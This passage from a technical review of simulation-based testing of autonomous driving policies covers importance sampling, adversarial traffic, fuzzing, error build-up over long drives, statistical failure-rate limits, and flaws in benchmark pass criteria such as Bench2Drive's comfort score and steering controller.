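Importance sampling estimates the rate from deliberately hard tests. The tester draws situations from a distribution q, in which dangerous behaviour is common, and then gives each crash a weight to correct for this:

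estimated accident rate = (1/N) × sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that crash

Here N is the number of runs, p(xᵢ) is the probability of situation i in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. If a situation is ten times as common in the test as on the road, a crash in it counts as a tenth of a crash.

In the crossing example, the tester could make the pedestrian slow down by 0.1 m/s per step on average. About half of the runs would then end in a collision. A collision in which the pedestrian slowed by exactly 0.4 m/s would count as 0.135 of a collision, and one in which the pedestrian slowed by 0.6 m/s would count as 0.018. The weighted average is still 2.3%, but estimating it with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 230 runs, compared with about 4,300 ordinary random runs.

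In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used rare-event simulation to test a complete driving system with learned perception. In a highway scenario, the method was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling, depending on the case.

The method strictly requires q to allow every situation that could occur in normal traffic and cause an accident, a condition that *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states mathematically. If the test never includes cyclists, the estimate leaves out every cyclist accident, and the results will not reveal the gap. The estimate also depends on how accurate p is. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average wherever the car is, which real pedestrians may not do.

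### Making camera video of hostile traffic

Most search methods move vehicles around on a map, but testing an end-to-end policy on recorded drives also requires matching camera images. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that generates them. The program takes a scene from the nuScenes recordings and picks one of the other vehicles as the adversary. A model trained on human driving proposes paths for this vehicle, and a physics simulation checks how the vehicle would follow them. The program scores paths higher if they stay on the road and pass close to the test car without hitting anything, then varies the best ones and repeats. Only the final path goes to an image generator, which makes video for six cameras. One scene takes about 14 minutes on a server with four graphics processors.

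To keep the tests fair, the program discards any scene in which the test car would hit something on its original recorded path. This leaves 156 scenes. The table shows how often each policy's three-second plan led to a collision, averaged over the plan.

| Policy | Ordinary scenes, regenerated video | Hostile scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% |
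| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The ordinary scenes in the table went through the same image generator, so artificial-looking video cannot explain the 7- to 19-fold rise. In one scene, UniAD predicted that a vehicle overtaking on the right would turn right, and UniAD failed to give way.

The test is open-loop, however, and the hostile vehicle follows a fixed path, so some of the collisions may not be the policy's fault.

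Xu and colleagues also took the scenes in which one policy failed and ran the other three policies on them. The others failed in 45–85% of these scenes, which the paper presents as evidence of shared weaknesses. But each scene contains about 39 separate plans, and a single collision counts as failing the scene, so high failure rates are likely even if the policies' weaknesses are unrelated. A fair test would compare these rates with each policy's failure rate across all 156 scenes.

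### Turning up the aggression

In *Challenger*, the hostile vehicle doesn't respond to the policy. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained one that does. At each step, it can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. A setting α, from 0 to 90°, controls how hostile it is:

reward = sin α × obstruction + cos α × own progress + road and collision terms

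The obstruction term rewards the vehicle for blocking the test car's path, braking sharply near it or bringing it to a stop. Over five levels, α rises from 9°, where progress has about six times the weight of obstruction, to 81°, where the weights are reversed. The table shows collision rates at a junction without traffic lights.

| Tested driver | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
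|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the policy with memory was the most robust, but it crashed in 30% of runs at the mildest level, where the others almost never crashed. The policies' results barely differed at the top two levels.

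Although α changes gradually across the scale, the hostile vehicle loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 and gains one from level 3. The jump in crashes after level 2 may therefore come from this switch as much as from the change in α. Above level 2, the vehicle is in effect trying to be hit, and the experiment includes no second driver to show whether anyone could have avoided it. The difficulty of each level also depends on the road. When traffic merged, the rule-based driver crashed in only 16% of runs at level 5.

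*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) uses several vehicles that work together to surround the test car. These vehicles are not allowed to hit anything or leave the road, so a crash is more likely to be the policy's fault. The method raised the rate of detected safety violations by up to 136% over an earlier technique.

### Fuzzing compared with random tests

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where one program feeds another many altered inputs until something breaks. For driving, the input is usually the starting situation: the route, the weather and each vehicle's position. The fuzzer changes a few of these values, runs the policy and keeps the promising versions to change further. *MDPFuzz* (2021), an early example, keeps a changed situation if it lowers the policy's total reward or leads to unfamiliar states. Unlike adaptive stress testing, this kind of fuzzer doesn't choose a new disturbance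 at every moment, and it usually ignores how likely the situation is.

Kang, You and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026). For driving, they tested Roach, a reinforcement learning policy, in CARLA. Each method had 12 hours and the same 100 starting situations, and they repeated the experiment five times. To exclude impossible situations, they counted a failure only if a stronger policy, CaRL, completed the same run.

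| Method | Runs | Valid failures (± standard deviation) | Kinds of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,377 | 157 ± 7 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 ± 160 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 ± 133 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 ± 18 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 ± 58 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 ± 52 | 8.4 |

A program that groups similar failures produced the last column. MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds, much like the original version of adaptive stress testing. Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz because Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2025) had found in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* that simpler rules often worked better than MDPFuzz's original way of steering the search.

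Random testing surprisingly beat two of the fuzzers. Kang and colleagues say that QDFuzz outperformed random testing in CARLA, but QDFuzz's results varied so much that five repetitions are too few to establish this. G-Model, which learns what normal situations look like and then generates unusual ones, improved on random testing most consistently. It found about 20% more failures, and more kinds of failure.

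The gap is small partly because Roach fails often. It failed in 7.2% of 1,000 random situations, so a tester can find failures without a guided search. A guided search helps more when failures are rare, but this experiment does not test that case for driving. The failure count is also generous, because it includes runs in which the car didn't arrive within 200 time steps, and two failures count separately if they differ at all in their start or path.

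Kang and colleagues recommend combining methods because different methods almost never found failures from the same starting situations. Newer methods may outperform random testing by a wider margin. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports reducing testing effort by more than half compared with random testing across four benchmarks.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

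Lee and colleagues point out that methods that search for failures generally cannot prove that a policy has none. Formal verification can prove this by checking every possible case in a mathematical model, but it becomes impractical for systems as complex as a car in traffic.

If N independent random runs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For example, 3,000 runs without a failure suggest a rate below 0.1% for the simulator and traffic used in the test. A guided search that finds no failure gives no such limit, because its runs are not random draws from normal traffic and may all have tested similar, harmless situations.

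A search that finds no failures covers only the disturbances and run length that the tester allowed. Koren and colleagues tried limits of 50, 75 and 100 time steps per run and found that only 100 was long enough to cover their crossing scene. With the shorter limits, a search could have found no failures only because the runs stopped too soon.

A drop in the number of failures after retraining needs the same caution, because it may not carry over to another program's tests. Kang and colleagues retrained a simulated walking robot on the failures that QDFuzz found. After retraining, QDFuzz found 42% fewer failures than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more.

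A search that finds no faults is more convincing if the same program, with the same budget, has already found faults that engineers deliberately planted in a similar policy. The tested policy is then probably free of faults that are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

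## Long routes and long hours of driving

Most of the runs described so far last seconds or minutes, while a taxi or lorry may be on the road all day. Some problems take hours to develop, so adding more short runs will not expose them.

### Four effects of driving for longer

A longer drive tests a driving system in four ways. The car is more likely to encounter rare events, such as a cyclist riding on the wrong side of the road. Small errors in steering or position have more time to add up. The software can run out of memory, its clocks can drift out of sync, and old data can fail to clear. Conditions also change slowly, as when the sun sets or dirt collects on a lens.

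Testers often replace one long run with many short ones, which they can do in parallel and repeat easily. Each short run starts with the car back in its lane and may restart the software.

| Effect | What many short runs still test | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Most of them, if the total distance and the mix of situations stay the same | Events with a long lead-up, such as a traffic jam that takes 20 minutes to form |
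| Small driving errors | Errors that grow within one run | Errors that need longer than one run to grow |
| Build-up in the software | Almost nothing, if the software restarts each time | Full memory, drifting clocks, old stored data |
| Gradual change | Separate conditions, such as noon, dusk and night | The change from one condition to the next |

Resets can also cause failures, because each new scene may begin with an invalid starting position, whereas a continuous drive starts only once. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy called Gigaflow on 44,097 recorded scenes of eight seconds each, or about 98 hours of driving. The policy had 187 collisions. In about 78 of them, the car already overlapped another road user, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began.

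### How small driving errors build up

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what an expert driver did in each recorded situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small prediction errors can do disproportionate harm on a long drive.

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and every step that goes badly costs at most 1 point. In the situations that the expert meets, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. Then

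policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + C × T² × ε

where C is a constant. T is squared because a longer drive brings more mistakes and leaves more driving for each mistake to spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term as the policy's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

A policy that decides 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions in a minute and 72,000 in an hour. Suppose it makes one mistake per 100,000 decisions and never recovers. On average, it would spend 0.6% of a one-minute drive off course, but 29% of a one-hour drive. If it recovered from every mistake within two seconds, it would be off course about 0.04% of the time on either drive.

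The bound describes the worst case. It uses the error rate on the expert's own drives and assumes nothing about how well the policy drives in other situations, so a real policy may do much better.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that when a policy is trained with DAgger, its extra loss grows only in proportion to the length T, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action with limited loss. In DAgger, the policy drives and the expert labels the situations it gets into.

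Foster and colleagues also proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the squared growth without this extra labelling. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the network can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters throughout the drive. It also assumes training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. The demonstrations must be as long as the test, so the proof does not guarantee that half-minute clips prepare a policy for an hour of driving.

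The classic bound counts each choice as right or wrong, but a steering angle is continuous and nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long.

### Why drift often shows up within seconds

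Whether an error grows depends on how the car responds to it. Suppose that each decision adds 1 cm of sideways error and multiplies the existing error by a factor a:

next error = a × current error + 1 cm

If a is 0.9, the policy corrects a tenth of its error at each decision, and the error levels off at 10 cm. If a is 1, the policy corrects none of it, and the error reaches 50 cm after 50 decisions, or 2.5 seconds at 20 decisions a second. If a is 1.1, the error reaches 11.6 m in the same time.

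A policy that makes its own errors worse will fail even on a short route, but one that keeps correcting them is no closer to leaving the road after an hour than after a minute. For such a policy, a longer drive matters mainly because it includes more places where the correction might fail, such as the junctions where Gao and colleagues found most of the problems.

Errors that nothing corrects build up slowly over a long drive. If a car estimates its position only from the rotation of its wheels and overestimates distance by 0.5%, its estimate is off by 75 cm after 150 m and by 50 m after 10 km, so a short test would miss this fault.

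Testers can add time-correlated steering noise to make a car drift quickly, instead of waiting for it to drift on its own. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, proposes starting the car 1, 2 or 3 m from the lane centre, with its heading up to 30° off. The policy passes if, within five seconds, it gets to less than 0.5 m and 5° from the correct line and stays there for a second. Kieto has not yet run this test, but it would show how large an error the policy can correct.

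### How route length changes the score

Routes in CARLA benchmarks range from 150 m in Bench2Drive to an average of 12.4 km in the official validation routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept Fail2Drive's routes short to trace each failure to a single event, and left route completion out of their results because cars nearly always finish such short routes.

Route length affects the driving score even if the quality of the driving stays the same. Suppose a car hits other vehicles at a constant average rate of 0.2 collisions per kilometre, each collision is independent of the others, and the car always drives on to the end. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. Over L kilometres, the average penalty factor is

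exp(−0.2 × L × (1 − 0.6)) = exp(−0.08 × L)

| Route | Length | Time at 10 m/s | Average penalty factor | Routes with no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 150 m | 15 s | 0.988 | 97% |
| Fail2Drive | 219 m | 22 s | 0.983 | 96% |
| Longest6 | 1.5 km | 2.5 min | 0.887 | 74% |
| Example | 10 km | 17 min | 0.449 | 14% |
| CARLA validation | 12.4 km | 21 min | 0.371 | 8% |

A car that has about 0.2 collisions per kilometre would score about 99 on Bench2Drive's 150 m routes and 45 on a 10 km route. Its score on the 150 m routes would fall to 90 only if it had almost 1.8 collisions per kilometre, nine times as many.

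Route completion also falls as routes get longer. If a car gets stuck or permanently leaves its route 0.2 times per kilometre, it completes an average of 98.5% of a 150 m route but only 43% of a 10 km one.

The CARLA Leaderboard's 2025 formula reduces but does not remove the effect of route length on the penalty factor. A car that runs 0.2 red lights per kilometre has an average penalty factor of 0.55 over 10 km under the old formula and 0.61 under the new one. Over 150 m, the average is 0.99 under both formulas.

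Real benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as length. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 73.33% success rate on Bench2Drive for its policy, CriticVLA. At a constant failure rate, the policy would fail about twice per kilometre and have almost no chance of completing a 10 km route without failing. But Bench2Drive has 220 difficult events in 33 km, and ordinary roads have far fewer over the same distance. To get a realistic failure rate, a tester would have to weight each event by how often it happens on the road, as in importance sampling.

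As in the test of faster control updates, a policy can drive much further without scoring higher. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy learn by driving among each other. On a set of CARLA test routes, one policy completed 56% of the distance on average and the other 84%. Their driving scores were almost the same, at 30 and 29, because the second policy lost more to infraction penalties (a factor of 0.41, compared with 0.60). Reporting infractions per kilometre alongside the score makes such differences visible.

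### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow, which also learned by self-play, has by far the longest distance between incidents. In simulation, it drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, before colliding or leaving the road. Running a red light did not count as an incident.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the 17.5 years as continuous driving, but each simulation lasted only ten minutes, so the total equals about 920,000 separate drives. The average speed works out to about 20 km/h, which means a car covered a little over 3 km in each one. Those drives are good evidence about rare events in that simulated traffic, but not about anything that takes longer than ten minutes to develop.

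The traffic was also unusually easy to predict. The same policy drove all 50 vehicles in each simulation, with settings chosen for cautious driving. The team removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement used in training and made each car treat itself as 10 cm larger on every side. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly rather than finding them in camera images.

Gigaflow had collisions much sooner in other traffic. The team ran it three times on the 36 Longest6 routes in CARLA, about 160 km in all, and it collided with vehicles and pedestrians. Even one collision in 160 km is a rate almost 19,000 times as high as one in 3 million km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame most of the infractions in CARLA on the benchmark, including pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road and don't react to the car. That may be fair, but real pedestrians sometimes do the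 same. The distance between incidents therefore depends on the surrounding traffic as well as the policy.

The paper reports that human drivers in the United States have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km nationally, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The 33-fold gap shows how much crash rates depend on the place and on what counts as a crash. Neither rate is a fair comparison with Gigaflow, because human drivers also have to cope with bad weather and hidden pedestrians.

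When incidents are this rare, errors in the simulator can cause most of them. The team found that map files contained false gaps between lanes, some less than 1 mm wide, which the simulator treated as off-road. They watched videos of collisions and road departures to separate such errors from bad driving. Any claim of a very long distance between incidents needs the same check.

Sisask and colleagues set out to build a similar system for the city of Tartu in Estonia, training on drives of 20 to 40 seconds. Their better policy scored 23 on Longest6, compared with Gigaflow's 92. The short training drives may be one reason for the gap, but their networks were also about a tenth of the size, had never trained on CARLA's maps and received no penalty for ignoring stop signs. Some routes ended in a standoff, where the car pulled out to pass another vehicle, met oncoming traffic, and neither driver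 gave way. In a short test, a standoff like this wastes only a few seconds, but on a long route it can keep the car from driving most of the remaining distance.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) narrowly beats Gigaflow on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, scoring 94.19 to Gigaflow's 93.8. These scenes last about 15 seconds, so the result does not show which policy would drive further between incidents. Most of TerraZero's training also takes place around single junctions, and the team leaves longer drives across a city to future work.

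### Driving for hours without a reset

The standard tests in CARLA, nuPlan, Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive all restart after seconds or minutes, so none of them runs a policy for hours at a time.

Kieto let a policy drive for hours in CARLA and reports no collisions and no human intervention. The policy had learned by behaviour cloning from about 3.3 hours of driving, in 448 half-minute recordings. It could also drive in a town that was not in its training data. The result shows that errors do not have to build up over thousands of decisions, even when a policy is trained only on short clips.

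However, it is weak evidence about safety. The roads had no other traffic or pedestrians, the weather never changed, and Kieto kept no log of distances or infractions. The policy also received points along the lane centre, worked out from a map and the car's true position, which always showed how far the car had drifted. In some runs, the car left its lane or the road and then steered back. Leaving the road would have counted as an incident under the definition used for Gigaflow.

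An older test covered about three hours and 100 miles of recorded routes. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), which introduced an early NVIDIA steering network, counted a simulated human intervention whenever the car strayed more than 1 m from the lane centre. Each intervention put the car back in the centre and counted as six seconds of human driving:

autonomy = 1 − (number of interventions × 6 s) / total time

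In three hours, an autonomy of 98% would allow 36 interventions, or one every 4.5 km. Because the car returned to the centre after each intervention, the test measured how often it drifted, but not what would have happened without the intervention.

### Build-up inside the software

Software can fail after hours of running even if every driving decision is sound. A program that leaks 1 MB of memory each second would pass any number of 15-second tests but fill 16 GB in about four and a half hours.

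Clock drift can cause a similar delayed failure. Suppose a car's camera and lidar have separate clocks that drift apart by 20 microseconds every second. The clocks differ by 0.3 milliseconds after 15 seconds and by 72 milliseconds after an hour. A car at 10 m/s travels 72 cm in 72 milliseconds. Kieto's software pairs an image with a lidar scan only if their timestamps differ by no more than 75 milliseconds. In a real car with these clocks, that rule would start rejecting correctly matched pairs after 62.5 minutes. In CARLA, both sensors use the simulator's clock, so even a run of many hours would not reveal the problem.

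A policy's own memory matters too. Kieto's policy uses only the last five frames, a quarter of a second, so nothing it saw in the first hour of a drive can affect its decisions in the second hour. Sisask and colleagues trained two policies, one of which contains an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from each step to the next. The LSTM policy trained on drives of under a minute but was tested on routes that take several minutes. On Longest6, it completed 36% of the distance, compared with 67% for the other policy, which uses only the current situation. The networks differ in other ways, so memory may not be the cause. Clearing the LSTM's memory every 30 seconds and running the same routes again would help show whether it is.

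Testers can separate problems that build up in the software from driving errors that grow along a route by resetting only the software or only the scene. If they keep the software running for hours but move the car to a new scene every minute, driving errors have little time to grow. Any decline between the first hour and the last, on the same scenes, then points to the software. They can also restart the software several times during one long drive.

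### What driving without a failure proves

Suppose a car drives a distance T without a failure. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of such a clean run is

P(no failure) = exp(−λT)

The chance of driving a distance T without a failure is 5% when the failure rate λ is about 3/T. At any higher rate, there would be at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/T is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a distance T with no failures. This is the 3/N limit for N independent runs without a failure, applied to distance.

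After 1,000 km without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.003 per kilometre, or one failure every 333 km. The true rate may be much lower. If the car fails once in the 1,000 km, the highest plausible rate rises to about one failure every 211 km.

To show that a car crashes no more often than once every 829,000 km, testers would have to drive it about 2.5 million km without a crash. At 40 km/h, this would take one car seven years of non-stop driving.

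Hours of driving without a collision are weaker evidence of a low collision rate than they might seem. Kieto used training recordings with a target speed of 29 km/h. At that speed, ten hours without a collision would cover 290 km and rule out only rates above about one collision every 97 km, and only on empty roads.

The limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The test roads, traffic and weather match those in which the car will drive. Repeating the same loop with the same traffic adds distance but little evidence.
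- The software stays the same. If engineers fix a fault and change the policy, they have to start counting again from zero.
- The testers notice every failure, and they decide what counts as one before the test starts.
- The failure rate does not change with time.

The last assumption fails when faults build up in the software as it runs. If a memory leak crashes the software after four and a half hours, a thousand one-hour runs with a restart before each will show no failures. The formula would then put the failure rate below one per 333 hours, even though the software would crash in every five-hour shift.

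## How benchmarks decide that a run has passed

A failure rate means little without a definition of failure. Benchmarks use several kinds of pass criteria, and the same run can pass under one and fail under another.

### Four criteria applied to one run

The strictest criterion allows no violation at any point. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests learned cruise control, counts a run as safe only if the car never collides and always keeps the required gap to the vehicle ahead.

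A minimum-score criterion is less strict, because good driving on the rest of the route can make up for one mistake. A limited-drop criterion fails the policy if its score under stress is more than a set amount below its score in the nominal run. A recovery criterion allows stress to push the car off course, but requires the car to return safely to normal driving soon afterwards.

Suppose a car drives a 1 km route and scores 100 in the nominal run. In the stress test, simulated glare blinds its camera for ten seconds, starting 400 m into the route. The car drifts within its lane and runs a red light. It returns to the centre of the lane three seconds after the glare ends and finishes the route with a driving score of 70.

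| Criterion | Rule in this example | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | No infractions | One red light | Fail |
| Minimum score | Driving score of at least 60 | 70 | Pass |
| Limited drop | No more than 20 points below the nominal run | 30 points below | Fail |
| Safe recovery | No collision, and back within 0.5 m of the lane centre in 5 seconds | Back in 3 seconds | Pass |

Whether a run passes the limited-drop criterion depends partly on how well the car drives without stress. If the car had run the same red light in the nominal run, both runs would have scored 70 and the car would have passed. The criterion can therefore favour weak policies. In the camera-noise test by Fang and colleagues, TCP-traj lost 2.5 points and SimLingo lost 20.4. With a limit of 10 points, TCP-traj would pass and SimLingo would fail, although SimLingo drove better with the noise.

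Whether a run reaches a minimum score depends on the scoring formula. If the car in the example had hit another vehicle instead of running the light, it would have scored exactly 60 with multiplied penalties and passed. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the newer CARLA formula with a coefficient of 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, so the same collision would score 100 / 1.7 = 58.8 and the run would fail.

The result also depends on how a benchmark treats slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that a policy called Hydra-NeXt gets a driving score of 65.89 under rules that penalise slow driving, and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's rules, which report speed separately and allow more time. With a pass mark of 70, the policy would pass only under Bench2Drive's rules.

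### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if six measures of acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight policies.

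A stationary car meets every limit, so every second it waits counts as comfortable. Errors in the code, however, made almost all real driving count as uncomfortable. For example, the code compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so it treated a gentle turn of 2° per second as about 115° per second.

Correcting the code lowered the correlation to 0.66. The team then divided each route into 100 equal lengths instead of one-second pieces, so that a stationary car scored nothing, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

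| Policy | Driving score | Time standing still | Original comfort | Comfort by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 46.18 | 47.6% | 45.95 | 37.21 |
| UniAD | 37.58 | 45.7% | 39.28 | 72.93 |
| SimLingo | 87.68 | 32.2% | 31.71 | 25.86 |
| CaRL | 81.82 | 24.8% | 22.81 | 71.84 |
| Orion | 75.33 | 23.1% | 14.76 | 75.98 |
| PDM-Lite | 96.59 | 20.4% | 22.77 | 35.82 |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 19.8% | 19.58 | 29.20 |
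| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 7.1% | 7.75 | 50.28 |

Only VAD, UniAD and SimLingo, the three policies that stood still the longest, would have passed under the original score with a pass mark of 30.

The original score also made good driving look uncomfortable, with a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score. Policies that got stuck scored low on driving and high on comfort. When the team used the distance-based score and adjusted for speed, they found no clear relationship, though eight policies are too few to rule out a weak one.

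The fall to 0.06 does not prove that the new score matches what passengers feel, because the team designed the score to remove the effect of standing still. Better evidence is that policies that drove faster relative to the surrounding traffic tended to get lower comfort scores, as one would expect, whereas the original score showed no clear link with speed.

### A controller that steered for the policy

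Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found another problem in the software that turns a planned path into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 m along the policy's own path and another towards a target point on the assigned route. It uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or if the car is far from its planned path. In some scenarios, the route angle replaced the policy's steering in more than half of all frames.

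The team removed the replacement and reran UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also tested a baseline that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route's target point.

| Driver | Default controller | Without steering replacement | With target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
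| Baseline without sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

Without the replacement, UniAD's driving score fell by almost two-thirds, and it completed none of the ten routes successfully, down from three. VAD's score barely changed. The blind baseline scored within five points of both policies under the default controller and succeeded on two routes, so it would meet a pass mark of 45 on these routes.

The last column of the table shows results after correcting a mismatch in the navigation input. The target point was typically about 5 m ahead of the car in the training data, but 65 m ahead in UniAD's test. Some of UniAD's poor steering therefore came from inputs unlike those in its training.

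Dev10's ten routes may also exaggerate the effect. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, 18% lower than the 45.81 in the original Bench2Drive experiments, although the two full tests may differ in other ways. On Dev10, its score fell by 51%. The problem also affects only policies that use the default controller, and only UniAD and VAD did so among the eight.

A pass under the default controller reflects how the policy and controller perform together. It can be useful to a team that will install both in a car, but it does not show that the policy can correct its own drift. It also gives little evidence of how the policy would swerve around an obstacle, because the controller may replace a sharp swerve with a gentler turn towards the route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend publishing the score without the replacement next to any score obtained with it.

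Testers can find out which parts of a system were needed for a pass by removing them one at a time. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) does this for a nuPlan scene in which a policy hits a vehicle entering its path. An added network prevents the collision with three brief interventions, and the original policy resumes after each one. Removing either of the first two interventions causes the collision again, while removing the third only reduces the smallest gap between the vehicles.

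### Judging a stunt turn

In a J-turn, a car driving backwards spins 180° and continues in the same direction of travel, facing forwards. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned controller called G-Maneuver that performs this turn. G-Maneuver sets a schedule of five phases, each with a fixed command and a condition for moving on to the next, whereas most driving policies choose a new command at every moment.

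The controller had succeeded in 90.11% of trials during development, all on dry asphalt and from one starting condition. For the new test, the team ran 1,152 simulated trials that covered every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the turn, four reversing speeds, three switching angles, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. A trial had to pass two separate tests:

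- **Completion.** The car turned by 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active.
- **Recoverability.** For the last half second before the controller handed over, the car rotated by no more than 20° per second, and its direction of travel was within 15° of the way it was facing.

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%). In 20 of these, it was still spinning or sliding at the handover, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9%). Most of the others turned too little, including 299 that turned less than 30°.

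Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall from 90.11% to conditions that never varied during training. But they also varied the reversing speed and the angle at which the controller changes phase, two values that the controller normally sets itself. Six of the 12 combinations of these values had no accepted trials, while the best had 54 out of 96.

Every trial failed when it began half a second after the simulator placed the car, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those trials, the best combination passed 54 of 72 trials (75%). The 16.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the controller would succeed on a real road with well-chosen settings.

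In the study, the simulator's built-in score measured the turn over the whole run, including the time after the handover, and allowed an error of 25°. It passed 156 trials and the team accepted 195, but only 80 trials met both standards. Collision warnings that the simulator raised while resetting the scene also caused the score to reject 73 acceptable trials.

Even the best settings differed between the two methods. The combination with the highest pass rate under the built-in score, 54.2%, had no passing trials under the stricter test. With those settings, the car typically turned only 158° under the controller and coasted through the rest.

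### Whether passing a hard test implies passing an easier one

Testers could save many runs if a pass in a hard situation guaranteed a pass in every easier one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a test method on this idea. They looked at cars that have to give way, for example when joining a main road or crossing a junction. For a crossing, the gap to an approaching vehicle must be at least

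gap = time to clear the junction × speed of the approaching vehicle

If the car needs 3 seconds for a manoeuvre and the other vehicle drives at 10 m/s, the gap must be at least 30 m. If nothing else changes, a manoeuvre that is safe with a 30 m gap is also safe with a 40 m gap. Every manoeuvre that is safe in the harder situation is safe in the easier one, and usually others are too.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a driving system rational if, whenever it passes a test, it also passes the easier ones. Five of the eight systems studied failed this condition: Apollo, which has separate modules for perception and planning, and all four end-to-end policies (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). In 1.7–7.3% of the end-to-end tests, depending on the policy and the type of road, the policy failed in a situation easier than one it had passed.

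Some of these failures may be due to chance, because CARLA's camera images vary slightly between runs and LMDrive picks lidar points at random. A policy that fails now and then could therefore happen to fail an easier test. But in most failures at junctions with yield signs, the policy drove into a gap that was too small. The team counts these failures separately, although a policy that had safely waited when the gap was smaller could have waited again, so their count of inconsistent behaviour may be too low.

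In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), all four end-to-end policies did fairly well at merging and badly at yield signs, where three of them mostly broke traffic rules, for example by entering the junction while another vehicle was in it. LMDrive often turned right when its route went straight on. At traffic lights, InterFuser and MILE succeeded fairly often, but only because they drove on whatever the colour of the light.

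Small changes that should make no difference can also alter a policy's decision. In one merging test, LMDrive safely joined the road ahead of a vehicle 35 m from the merge point. With a second vehicle 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

These results add to the doubts about the Munich team's assumption that a pass at the highest severity level covers the lower ones.

### Passing by not driving

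Suppose the car in the glare example stops when the glare begins and never moves again. It commits no infractions, so it passes the no-violation criterion, which it failed when it drove on. It also passes the recovery criterion if it stopped near the centre of its lane, but it fails the minimum score criterion because it completed only 40% of the route.

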